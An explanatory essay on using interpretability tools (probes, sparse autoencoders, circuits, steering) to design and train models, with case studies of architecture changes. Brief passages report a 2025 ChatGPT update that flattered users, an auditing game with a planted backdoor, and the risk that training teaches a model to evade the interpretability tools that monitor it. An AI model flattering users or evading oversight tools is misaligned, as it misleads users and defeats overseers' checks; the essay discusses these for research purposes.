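# Using interpretability tools to design machine learning systems, and whether the tools can keep up with larger models

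## How networks are trained and what interpretability tools read from them

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies what a neural network computes between its input and its output. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, which a training procedure sets automatically. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Researchers mostly use interpretability tools to inspect a model after training, but the tools can also help people choose the next model's architecture, training data and rewards. How well they can do that depends on how training changes a network and what the tools can read from the result.

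### The training step

A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion of them. A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or parts of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The loss measures how bad those probabilities were. For language models, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 1.39 if that probability was one in four, 0.69 if it was one in two, and zero if the model was certain. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe the objective of minimizing this loss in an equivalent form, as maximizing the summed log-probability of the training text.

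The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone went up slightly. A training step computes the gradient on a batch of text and moves every parameter a little way against it:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that the developers choose. If it is 0.001 and a parameter's entry in the gradient is 2, the step lowers that parameter by 0.002. Training consists of many such steps.

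*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, gives the example of training a model on correct maths answers written in pirate speech. One answer might be "Arr, 7 times 8 be 56, matey." The loss on that line is a sum with a term for each token, including both "56" and "matey". The same training step therefore pushes the parameters towards better arithmetic and more pirate talk, because the loss formula doesn't distinguish what the model is meant to learn from what is incidental. According to Goodfire, after enough of these texts the model is better at maths and always talks like a pirate.

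### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages, which differ in their data and often in their loss. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its makers released the data and code for every stage. According to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the developers first pretrained the models to predict the next token in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text. Two shorter stages of next-token prediction followed, one on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and the other on long documents. For the larger model, these three stages took about 47 days and everything afterwards took about nine days.

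Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained parameters and continues training on a much smaller dataset. Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts paired with example answers, and the loss is computed only on the answers. Xiao and Zhu say it usually uses tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, or fewer if the examples are good.

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate network (a reward model) to predict which response people prefer, and then trains the language model to score highly on it, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to pursue the same objective without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, keeps a frozen copy of the starting model for reference.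 Write p⁺ and p⁻ for the probabilities that the model in training gives to the better and the worse response, and q⁺ and q⁻ for the frozen copy's probabilities. Then

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p⁺/q⁺) − log(p⁻/q⁻) ] )

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the method discourages drift from the frozen copy. At the start, the two models assign the same probabilities, so the bracketed term is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the better response twice as likely as before and the worse one half as likely, then with β at 1 the loss falls to 0.22. The gradient raises the probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse, weighted by how wrongly the model currently orders the pair. The weight drops from 0.5 to 0.2 in this example, so a pair has less effect on training once the model orders it correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found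 that without the weight a model can degenerate.

DPO is one way to fix the pirate problem, as Goodfire acknowledges. Someone writes each solution twice, once plainly and once in pirate speech, and marks the plain version as better. The arithmetic is the same in both, so they differ mostly in style. But this requires a second dataset, and someone must first notice the pirate talk.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a variant now common for mathematics and code, in which a fixed rule, rather than a learned reward model, grades the answers. A rule that checks only the final number gives "56" full marks with or without pirate speech, so it puts no direct pressure on the model to keep or drop that style.

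### Activations and features

Parameters are fixed after training, but activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input, differ for every input. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each token has its own list of activations, which passes through a stack of blocks. Each block computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this list the residual stream. In GPT-3, the list has 12,288 entries and passes through 96 blocks.

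A single neuron (one unit in a layer) usually doesn't stand for one concept. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns across many activations that stand for a recognisable concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats the activations as a sum in which each feature present in the input adds its own direction, multiplied by how strongly it is present. This fits an older result about word representations, that the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lies near "queen".

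The term "feature" is loosely defined. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and chose one tentatively. Three years later, Sharkey and colleagues still found no satisfying formal definition, and they cite evidence that in some models not every concept corresponds to a direction.

### Superposition

There are also more concepts than dimensions. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The smallest interesting case has three features and two dimensions, and if the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. Call the features arithmetic, pirate speech and French:

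- arithmetic = (1, 0)
- pirate speech = (−0.5, 0.87)
- French = (−0.5, −0.87)

Multiplying the activations by a feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the products gives a reading of how strongly the feature is present. When the input contains only arithmetic, the activations are (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for arithmetic and −0.5 for each of the other two features. The negative readings are interference. They do no harm here because networks commonly apply a function, the ReLU, that turns negative numbers into zero, which leaves the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0.

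When arithmetic and pirate speech are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87). The reading for each is then 0.5, half of what it should be. When all three features are present, their directions cancel to (0, 0), the same as if none were present.

Accepting interference between features is worthwhile because the features are rare. If three features each appear independently in one input out of a hundred, two or more of them appear together in only about three inputs out of ten thousand. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains that the benefit of representing a feature grows in proportion to its probability p, while the harm from simultaneous interference grows with p squared, so the harm becomes negligible for rare features.

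Elhage and colleagues observed this in very small networks trained on artificial data. They gave a network with two dimensions five features of differing importance. When the data was dense (every feature usually present), the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Real networks can fit far more features, since the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. More generally, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a network can decode more features than it has dimensions as long as few are active at once and their directions are close to perpendicular.

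Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that it is uncertain how far the geometry of their toy networks carries over to real models. In the pirate data, the independence assumption fails because arithmetic and pirate speech always occur together. The toy networks tended to give such correlated features perpendicular directions, and merged them into one when there were too few dimensions to keep them separate. A large pretrained model has presumably been trained on pirate speech without arithmetic, so it probably has separate features for the two before fine-tuning begins.

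### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's labelled activations. To build one for pirate speech, a researcher runs the model on texts marked "pirate" or "not pirate", records the activations at some layer, and fits weights that separate the two groups. If the probe is linear, those weights are a direction in activation space. Probes take little compute to train, but they need well-chosen labelled data and find only the concepts that somebody thought to look for.

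Probes can also detect the wrong feature. Suppose every pirate text in the sample is a maths answer and every other text is ordinary prose. A probe meant to detect pirate speech would score perfectly even if it had picked up on arithmetic instead. Testing it on pirate stories without sums, and on sums without pirate speech, would expose the mistake.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It takes in a large collection of activations and gives out a dictionary of directions, along with a list, for each input, of the few dictionary entries that are active. It is itself a small neural network with two layers. The encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list f, most of whose entries should be zero. The decoder rebuilds an approximation x̂ by adding up the dictionary directions in the proportions that f gives:

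f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, the difference between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that keeps f sparse. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that a high λ gives short, readable lists but loses information, while a low λ rebuilds the activations well but gives lists too long to interpret.

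The penalty makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths even when its dictionary is correct. For a single feature present at strength 1, the value of f that minimises (1 − f)² + λf is 1 − λ/2, which is 0.9 when λ is 0.2. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage, for instance by penalising the number of active entries instead of their size.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a one-layer transformer. According to Anthropic's summary of the paper, they decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Dictionaries have since grown, though that doesn't establish whether they can cover a large model. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Qwen3, a family of open models, with dictionaries of roughly 16,000 and 65,000 entries and a target of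 80 or 160 active at a time. They measured how much of the variation in the activations the SAE captured, and how much worse the language model predicted text when the rebuilt activations replaced the real ones. Allowing more active entries barely changed the variation captured but generally made the model's predictions better. An SAE can therefore seem to rebuild activations accurately and still miss something the model uses.

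The dictionary's entries are unlabeled, so a person or another language model looks at the texts on which an entry is most active and proposes a label. Sharkey and colleagues warn that this procedure can produce plausible labels even for directions chosen at random.

### Circuit analysis

Features describe what is present at one point in the network. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out a computation, and circuit analysis tries to find that set for a given model and task. Researchers treat the network as a graph of parts and connections, and find the ones that matter by patching, which means running the model on one prompt while swapping in an activation recorded on another. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of running "The capital of France is" with activations patched in from "The capital of Italy is". If swapping one component moves the answer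 from Paris towards Rome, that component carries information about which country the prompt names. The swap can't show which components carry information that the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

With the pirate model, a researcher could patch between "7 times 8" and "7 times 9", both asked in pirate speech, and look for the components that shift the answer from 56 to 63. Because the accent is constant, the search would find the components that do the arithmetic. The researcher then works out what each component does and checks that the circuit they form reproduces the full model's behaviour. This check can make the circuit seem more accurate than it is. Sharkey and colleagues report work in which circuits matched the full model well on average over a dataset but poorly on individual examples.

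### Steering and causal evidence

In steering, a researcher changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, or subtracting it, at a chosen strength while the model runs. In the triangle above, a plain arithmetic prompt has activations (1, 0). Adding the pirate direction changes them to (0.5, 0.87), which raises the pirate reading from −0.5 to 0.5. It also lowers the arithmetic reading from 1 to 0.5, because the two directions overlap.

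A successful probe shows only a correlation: the activations carry information about a property, but the model may not use it. Testing whether it does requires changing the activations and watching the output, as steering and patching do. If subtracting the supposed pirate direction removes "Arr" and "matey" but leaves 56 in place, the direction helps cause the accent and has little or no effect on the sum.

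He and colleagues took both steps with refusals. They ran a harmful request and a refusal through a Qwen3 model and picked out the SAE features that fired most often and most strongly on the words of the refusal. This showed only a correlation. They then found that intervening on selected features while the model answered other requests could push it towards refusing. They counted any answer containing a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, which is a crude measure because a helpful reply that included an apology would also count.

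Causal tests also have weaknesses. If adding a direction to a model's activations produces a behaviour, the direction can cause that behaviour, but the model may normally produce it another way. A component may contribute to a behaviour even if removing it changes nothing, because other components sometimes compensate. A large enough change can also put the network in a state that no real input would produce, where it behaves oddly for reasons unrelated to the concept being tested.

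Even when steering removes the pirate accent cleanly, the accent returns once the researcher stops steering, because the method changes only the activations in a single run and not the parameters. Removing the accent permanently requires changing the parameters, usually through further training.

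## What deliberate design means and how it differs from checking a finished model

A developer who discovers that a new model always talks like a pirate can discard it and train another, or can work out what in the training produced the accent and change that. The second approach is deliberate design. The term comes from Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI when Evan Hubinger (2019) described Olah's thinking about the safety of artificial general intelligence in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation, though he wrote it after long exchanges with Olah. Olah replied in a comment that it was a pretty accurate description of his views, and gave much of the credit for the ideas to colleagues.

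### Four uses of interpretability

Hubinger lists four uses, in Olah's order of importance. The first is auditing, in which developers inspect a trained model before releasing it, and discard it and try again if it has learned something dangerous. Olah's team used an "auditing game" to test how reliably this works. One researcher tampers with a network, for instance by making it label pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles. Another has to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes.

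Machine learning researchers mostly try many techniques on a benchmark and keep whatever scores well. Olah wanted them to design models deliberately, by finding out why a model works and using that knowledge to decide how to build a better one.

In the third use, feedback on process, researchers make a reading of the model's internals part of the loss or reward, so that training favours some ways of reaching an answer over others. Olah compared this to asking students to show their work. In the last use, which treats the model as a microscope, researchers train it to predict data and then study what it has learned about the world, without letting it act. With a translation system, they would examine its knowledge of the two languages directly instead of giving it sentences to translate. Olah thought models used this way were unlikely to compete with systems that act.

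These uses differ in what people do with the finding. An audit leads to a decision about one existing model, and a microscope leads to knowledge about languages or proteins. Deliberate design leads to a decision about how to build or train a model. Feedback on process also changes training, but it can work without anyone understanding the model. For example, a probe for pirate speech could lower the reward on thousands of answers even if the developers had no idea where the accent came from. Olah distinguished feedback on process from deliberate design. Goodfire's "intentional design" covers both, which is more practical because a developer may well combine them.

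Interpretability research has not focused mainly on design. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, told the podcast AXRP (2023) that, to a first approximation, the work was entirely about the final network. He counted influencing training among its more ambitious applications. More recently, Orgad, Barez and colleagues proposed in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that interpretability be judged by the concrete decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field. That standard is broader than deliberate design, because an audit that stops a release would also meet it.

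### Does understanding a model show how to improve it?

Olah argued for deliberate design on the grounds that knowing why a model works shows how to improve it. A researcher who runs an ordinary experiment learns only whether the loss went up or down compared with a baseline. Olah put this at one or two bits of information, and thought that understanding the resulting model could yield orders of magnitude more. His example was InceptionV1, an image classifier in which the neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature all form in one place. Someone who wanted a model that detects curvature better might add neurons there.

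Olah also raised the main objection. While his team was working out where extra neurons might help, other people added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) broadened the objection, arguing that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. He added that interpretability mostly explains discoveries already made by other means. For example, researchers first observed grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data, and only then looked inside the network to explain it.

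Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied under Segerie's post that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before people knew what it was. That is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't show that the research will produce better models. Potts gives more direct evidence in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), where he lists improvements that followed from analysing networks, beginning with an image classifier from 2013. However, he counts informal and ad hoc analysis as interpretability, which makes the list longer than a sceptic would accept. When Segerie later reviewed his own post, he still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods on a realistic task, although he mentioned with interest a company that reported doing so with SAEs. He was no longer confident that the complaint would hold in future.

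Some sceptics cite Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods which use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Potts answers that a design can draw on interpretability without building any human knowledge into the model. Goodfire likewise wants only to control what networks learn in ordinary training, not to write them by hand.

The premise could be true but matter little in practice if running a hundred blind experiments costs less than understanding one model. That may change as models grow. Segerie quotes a researcher who was told that tinkering will become harder and more expensive, which might lead developers to look for ideas elsewhere, including in interpretability research.

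### Does the same understanding show how it will fail?

Olah also claims that people who know why a system works will know more about when it won't. Suppose circuit analysis showed that a model multiplies by recalling a memorised table that stops at 12 × 12. The developers would then know why it gets 7 × 8 right, and they could predict that it would struggle with 13 × 17 before testing it. They would also have an idea of how to fix the problem, perhaps by adding worked examples of long multiplication to the training data.

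Segerie replies that standards and benchmarks are among the more direct ways to reach the same goal. He points out that the people who found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards did not need interpretability. He also doubts that individual features show much about whether a model is dangerous. A feature that responds to guns could belong to a model that merely recognises them, and the properties that matter, such as skill at hacking, involve many parts that are harmless on their own.

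In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users extremely, and the two sides have drawn opposite lessons from it. Potts, who is sympathetic to interpretability, concedes that people detected the problem from the model's behaviour, and that OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives). As far as the public knows, nobody used circuits to find or fix it. Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, argues from the same case in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) that the tools are needed. OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that something was off, and Ho thinks that good debugging tools might have let them trace that impression to a cause. Potts has the better evidence, because Ho's argument depends on what might have happened. But behavioural testing didn't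 stop the release either, even with a warning from the testers.

Segerie and Ngo disagree about what safety by design requires. Segerie wanted developers to avoid building dangerous systems, so that nobody would need to examine their internals. Ngo answered that safety by design comes from understanding what happens inside the networks. The multiplication example only partly supports Ngo's view. Knowing about the memorised table exposes one kind of failure, but the developers would still know nothing about mechanisms they hadn't studied.

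### The bridge analogy

The remaining premise is about the people who build models. Not knowing how one's model works is normal in machine learning, and Olah thought this makes the ignorance hard to notice. He compared it to bridge building. People who have only seen bridges made by heaping up wood might not worry about a plan for a much larger heap. Once they had watched an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they would notice if nobody had done so for the next one. Nanda included the idea in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) as a possible "cultural shift" where the field comes to expect some understanding, so the remaining gaps become glaring.

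Olah tried to bring the shift about. Careers in machine learning depended largely on papers with record benchmark scores, so he founded *Distill*, a journal that gave academic credit for explaining and visualising models. Segerie suspects that it had the opposite effect, because its articles probably fascinated many newcomers to the field and so accelerated capabilities. He also argues that a little understanding breeds false confidence. After five hours studying one mechanism in a transformer, he felt that he understood far more than he did. In a later review, he quotes another researcher, Stephen Casper, complaining about a policy memo that called safety advocates silly on the grounds that mechanistic interpretability was already solved. But he also concedes in the review that he had been too dismissive of the indirect benefits of understanding.

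The analogy is weakest where Segerie criticizes it. An engineer's analysis of a bridge ends with the load it can bear, and anyone can see when that number is missing. A list of labelled features has no comparable end point, and readers can't tell from the list what it leaves out. Partial understanding seems more likely to alarm people when the method also measures what it has missed, as an SAE's reconstruction error does imperfectly.

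### The worry about capabilities

If interpretability helps people build better models, it may also help them build more powerful ones sooner, which Olah accepted was a real drawback. According to Hubinger, Olah thought the outcome depended on whether design based on understanding can beat automated approaches such as neural architecture search, in which a program tries many possible network layouts. If it can, AI will advance faster, but the field will also move towards understanding its models, which Olah expected to help considerably with safety. He was willing to bet that this benefit would outweigh the harm of faster progress. If it can't, developers will keep using automated search, and neither change will happen. Auditing would remain useful in either case.

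Understanding that makes a model more capable does not necessarily make it safer, though the reply assumes it does. Developers who discovered the memorised multiplication table could fix the model's arithmetic without learning whether it deceives its users. Interpretability could be good enough to remove bottlenecks long before it is good enough to find dangerous goals.

Segerie argued in 2023 that interpretability insights would be easier to apply to capabilities than to safety, because capabilities are easier to measure. His example was the logit lens, which reads a model's provisional prediction at an intermediate layer. He noted that researchers had used a very similar method to make models run faster rather than to detect deception, although the paper on faster models did not cite the logit lens.

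Olah asked researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, and almost all wanted practical steps for improving their models. He concluded that interpretability would grow much faster once it could offer such steps, and that it would begin to advance capabilities at the same time. He thought this was some way off, and said he would be more cautious about his argument if it were already happening.

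In his later review, Segerie judged that his warning about dual use was probably wrong, since interpretability had not significantly boosted capabilities. He still wouldn't have been very surprised if it one day led to models that learn from much less data. By Olah's reasoning, the lack of a significant boost is also a sign that deliberate design hasn't begun to work. So the evidence that makes dual use less worrying also weakens the claim that understanding models shows how to improve them.

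Goodfire says in an essay that it wants to speed up alignment techniques and isn't trying to build a general superintelligence. It also predicts that intentional design will give a dramatically better return on computing power. If that prediction is right, the method will advance capabilities whatever its makers intend.

### From open-loop to closed-loop training

Goodfire's February 2026 essay restates the case for deliberate design in terms of control engineering. An open-loop controller follows a fixed plan, like a heater on a timer, while a closed-loop controller measures the result and corrects for it, like a heater with a thermostat. According to Goodfire, training is usually closer to open-loop control. Developers choose the data and the objective, train the model, evaluate it, adjust the setup and start again, a process the company calls guess-and-check.

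Training has a feedback loop, but it responds only to the loss, which measures how well the model predicts and can't distinguish learning arithmetic from learning to talk like a pirate. Nobody corrects what the model is learning until an evaluation turns up a problem, and by then the developers have paid for the training run.

To design a model deliberately, developers would need to measure what each batch of data is about to teach it, decide which parts they want, and change the update to match. With the pirate data, interpretability tools would list the features that an update is about to strengthen. A person could then write "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate", and an algorithm would use the features' labels to suppress the changes that teach the accent and keep those that teach arithmetic. Goodfire also imagines a language model doing this for every example, guided by a written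 constitution. One attraction is that a sentence of criticism contains far more information than a single reward or a label showing which of two answers is better.

Guiding training with an interpretability tool works only as well as the tool measures the model. Goodfire acknowledges that the meaning of a model's components drifts during training, so labels that were accurate at the start can become inaccurate. Training may also teach the model to get around the tool, and this risk grows the more strongly training optimizes against the tool's measurements.

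Deliberate design also gives interpretability researchers a way to test their understanding of a model. A plausible description of a feature is hard to check, but it is easier to tell whether an attempt to train a model without an accent has worked. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind made a similar point in his reply to Segerie, saying that practical tasks keep researchers honest because those who have misunderstood the model will fail.

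### Cases on the border

Interpretability tools contribute to design, in the wider sense, when examining a model's internals changes how people build or train models. Three cases show what this definition includes and excludes.

If auditors find that a model has a pirate accent and the developers retrain with the same data and a new random starting point, they have used the audit only to reject a model. The audit becomes the first step of a design process if the auditors trace the accent to the maths answers in the data and the developers rewrite those answers. Charlie Steiner, whom Segerie quotes, says that retraining differs from tossing a coin again after it lands tails, because the next model will probably go wrong too unless the developers understand what happened.

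Shah went further in the discussion of Nanda's list. He argued that if an audit finds nothing wrong, the model would have been fine without it, and that if it finds something lethal, the developers hold the model back but a less careful laboratory releases a similar one. He therefore preferred using the tools during training. A year later he said he had understated the value of auditing, since a laboratory known to audit its models thoroughly might give its rivals less reason to race.

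Using a probe to filter training data is a form of design. Developers might run candidate texts through an existing model, use the probe to find those with pirate speech, and leave them out of the next dataset. This takes very little understanding, and a search for the word "Arr" might work almost as well. It is still a use of interpretability because the developers choose the data based on the model's activations.

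A runtime monitor is harder to classify as design or checking. It reads a model's activations while people are using the model, and blocks or flags an answer if it detects something unwanted. Goodfire's *Our Series B*, which announces an investment in the company, includes such monitors under intentional design. They are part of designing a product, but they fit better with checking because, like steering, they leave the model's parameters and training unchanged. That changes if the developers use the flagged answers to train the next version.

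### Where developers can intervene

Deliberate design covers very different kinds of work, depending on which part of the process developers change. They could respond to the pirate model in any of the following ways.

| Point of intervention | What the developers change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The network's components and how they connect | Add a component after finding that the network has no good way to carry digits in long multiplication |
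| Data | The examples the model trains on | Remove or rewrite answers that strengthen pirate features |
| Training step | The effect of an update on the parameters | Let an update improve arithmetic while holding back the accent |
| Objective | The loss or reward | Lower the reward when a probe detects pirate speech |
| Built-in structure | The form that part of the computation must take | Make the network represent style in labelled units that people can switch off |

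Built-in structure is meant to make a model readable, and can involve changes to the architecture, the objective or both. But designers usually change an architecture to make the model work better, and the result may be as hard to read as before.

Whether an interpretability tool changes the objective or the training step depends on how developers use it. Nanda (2026) distinguishes several methods in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Developers can add a probe's score to the loss and compute the gradient through the probe, which gives training precise directions for changing the score. In reinforcement learning, they can add the score to the reward without passing a gradient through the probe, so the model has to find what raises the score by trial and error. Both methods change the objective. Developers can also alter the activations during training,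 for example by adding a steering direction or removing an unwanted concept. This changes what the training step teaches but leaves the objective the same.

Developers need a different kind of understanding at each point where they intervene. A new architecture has no trained parameters to inspect, so they must rely on lessons from older models, which may not carry over. To choose data, they can examine an existing model similar to the one they plan to train. Building structure into a model reduces the need to decipher it afterwards, but they must choose that structure before training begins. To control individual training steps, they need an accurate reading of the model's current state, and Goodfire notes that any tool used this way must require little enough computation to be worth running.

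## Changes to model architecture that came from looking inside models

Architecture redesigns usually start from a fault in an existing model. In some published cases, researchers got the idea for the change from looking inside the model, while in others looking inside offered an explanation for a change they had already found by trial and error.

### Filters in an image classifier

Potts's list of improvements begins with a 2013 image classifier. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) studied the network that had won the ImageNet recognition contest the year before. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. This network's first layer had filters of 11 by 11 pixels and a stride of 4, meaning each filter moved four pixels at a time.

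Zeiler and Fergus's tool ran the network backwards. It kept one activation in a layer, set the others to zero and undid each operation in turn until it reached the pixels, producing a picture of the pattern that had caused the activation. The pictures showed that the first-layer filters responded to very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. The second layer showed aliasing, the false patterns that appear when something is sampled too coarsely, which Zeiler and Fergus attributed to the stride. They cut the filters to 7 by 7 and the stride to 2. The network's top-five error, the share of images for which none of its five best guesses was right, fell from 18.1% to 16.5%.

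Entries in the 2013 contest had already beaten the record, according to a footnote in the paper. The approach had more influence. *A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) treats it as a break with a period of "hit-and-trial". But *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) objects that interpreting such pictures is subjective, because the researchers who develop a method usually inspect the pictures themselves.

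Zeiler and Fergus used the pictures to decide where to look for improvements, but a modest sweep over filter sizes and strides would probably have found the same change. In the same paper, they ran similar experiments with layer sizes and found that enlarging three middle layers reduced the error further, to 16.0%.

### Stray tokens in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) begins with a problem in DINOv2, a vision model from Meta. LOST, a method that finds objects using a model's internal maps of an image, worked well with the original DINO but poorly with DINOv2.

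Darcet and colleagues found that about 2% of the tokens in DINOv2 had activations roughly ten times as large overall as the rest. These spikes were isolated and mostly in dull background areas. They appeared only in the three largest of six model sizes, and only after a third of training. A linear probe could tell where in the image an ordinary token came from 41.7% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time for a spike. On a dataset of cars, a classifier that saw a single token was right 85.2% of the time with a spike and 10.8% with an ordinary token. From these results, they inferred that the model was reusing patches with little information in them to store facts about the whole image.

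"Vision Transformers Need Registers" added four extra tokens, called registers, to give the model somewhere else to store information about the whole image. The model learns the registers' starting values and discards their outputs. With registers, the unusually large values in the image patches disappeared. Using DINOv2, the object-discovery method LOST improved from 35.3 to 55.4 on one benchmark, and accuracy at labelling every pixel rose from 46.6 to 47.9. LOST did slightly worse with registers when it used OpenCLIP, another vision model, and ordinary classification barely changed in any of the models.

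The inspection mattered more here than in the 2013 case, because anyone tuning the architecture for classification would have seen almost no reason to add registers. Darcet and colleagues credit a 2020 paper on adding similar memory tokens to translation models, so their contribution was a reason to use registers in vision models.

Later researchers accepted the diagnosis and looked for fixes that required less computation. Chen, Yan and colleagues (*Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, 2025) added registers to existing models without full retraining, by training a copy with registers to imitate the original. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the spikes to the neurons that create them and edited those neurons' activations instead.

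### Recall in cheaper language models

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Each token produces a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. The better one token's query matches another's key, the more of that token's value it receives. Comparing every pair of tokens takes a lot of computation for long texts, and by 2023 several designs that needed less computation seemed to predict text about as well.

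In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models and found that gated convolutions, which need less compute than attention, still trailed attention models by up to 2.1 points of perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better). On average, 82% of the gap came from tokens that completed a word pair from earlier in the same text, such as the surname in a second mention of "Tim Rice". These tokens made up 6.4% of the data, and an attention model with 70 million parameters predicted them better than a convolutional one with 1.4 billion.

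This was odd because gated convolutions had scored perfectly on artificial recall tests. Those tests required recalling only one item per input, while real text requires recalling many, at varying distances. When Arora and colleagues built a test with many queries, the convolutional models had to be wider to handle longer text. Their filters combine tokens at distances fixed in the weights, but the distance back to an earlier mention of "Tim Rice" varies from text to text.

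Based on this diagnosis, Arora and colleagues added three attention layers to a convolutional model and switched them on only at tokens that had already occurred in the text. At about 360 million parameters, this lowered perplexity from 11.01 to 9.54, compared with 9.44 for a full attention model. Switching attention on at randomly chosen tokens instead raised perplexity to 12.94, which is good evidence that the diagnosis was right.

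The same group then proved in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024) that any model that reads text step by step needs memory that grows with the length of the text to solve the many-query test. Their design, Based, combines a fixed-size summary of the whole text with exact attention over a short window of recent tokens, and designers can adjust how much memory it uses. At 1.3 billion parameters, it scored 6.22 points above Mamba, a strong rival, on tasks that depend on recall. It remained far behind full attention on some of these tasks, scoring 24.4% against 73.2% on one document-reading task.

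Both papers are good examples of designing from an explanation, but the explanation came from sorted errors, artificial tasks and proofs, not from reading activations or using other interpretability tools in the usual sense. Earlier researchers had already shown that hybrids of convolution and attention worked, but hadn't explained why the attention was needed.

### A worked example: attention sinks and gates

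A model converts attention scores into weights with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights always add up to one. When the text contains nothing relevant to an attention head (one of several units in a layer that attend separately), the head still has to distribute all of its weight among the tokens. Suppose it can attend to five tokens. If all the scores are equal, it takes in 20% of each token's value and adds a meaningless average to the residual stream. If the first token scores 8 and the others 0, the first gets 99.9% of the weight. The head then adds almost nothing if that token's value is close to zero.

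Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, saw heads doing this in BERT, an older language model. The Qualcomm researchers wanted to store activations as 8-bit numbers, which allow only 256 levels, but a few enormous activations made this difficult. If the levels stretch from −735 to 735, they lie almost six units apart, and anything smaller than about three rounds to zero. More than 97% of these outliers occurred at full stops, commas and the markers that separate sentences. The worst entry in the activations belonged to a head that put nearly all its attention on such tokens, whose values were tiny.

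The inferred cause of the outliers is that softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a head can approach "do nothing" only by making the gap between scores very large. Normalisation between the layers shrinks large activations, so the preceding block has to produce even larger ones to maintain that gap. Because the weights never reach zero, the gradient keeps increasing the outliers as training continues.

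**The change.** Bondarenko and colleagues proposed two ways for a head to do nothing without outliers. One stretches the softmax weights slightly below zero and clips them there, so that exact zeros become possible. The other is a gate:

output = σ(g) × (attention weights × values)

A small learned network computes the number g from the token's activations. If g is −5, the gate lets through 0.7% of the head's output, whatever the attention weights are.

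In a version of BERT with 109 million parameters, clipping cut the largest activation from 735 to 20. It also lowered perplexity after conversion to 8 bits from 1,294, a level at which the model is useless, to 4.55. Perplexity before conversion improved slightly, from 4.49 to 4.41.

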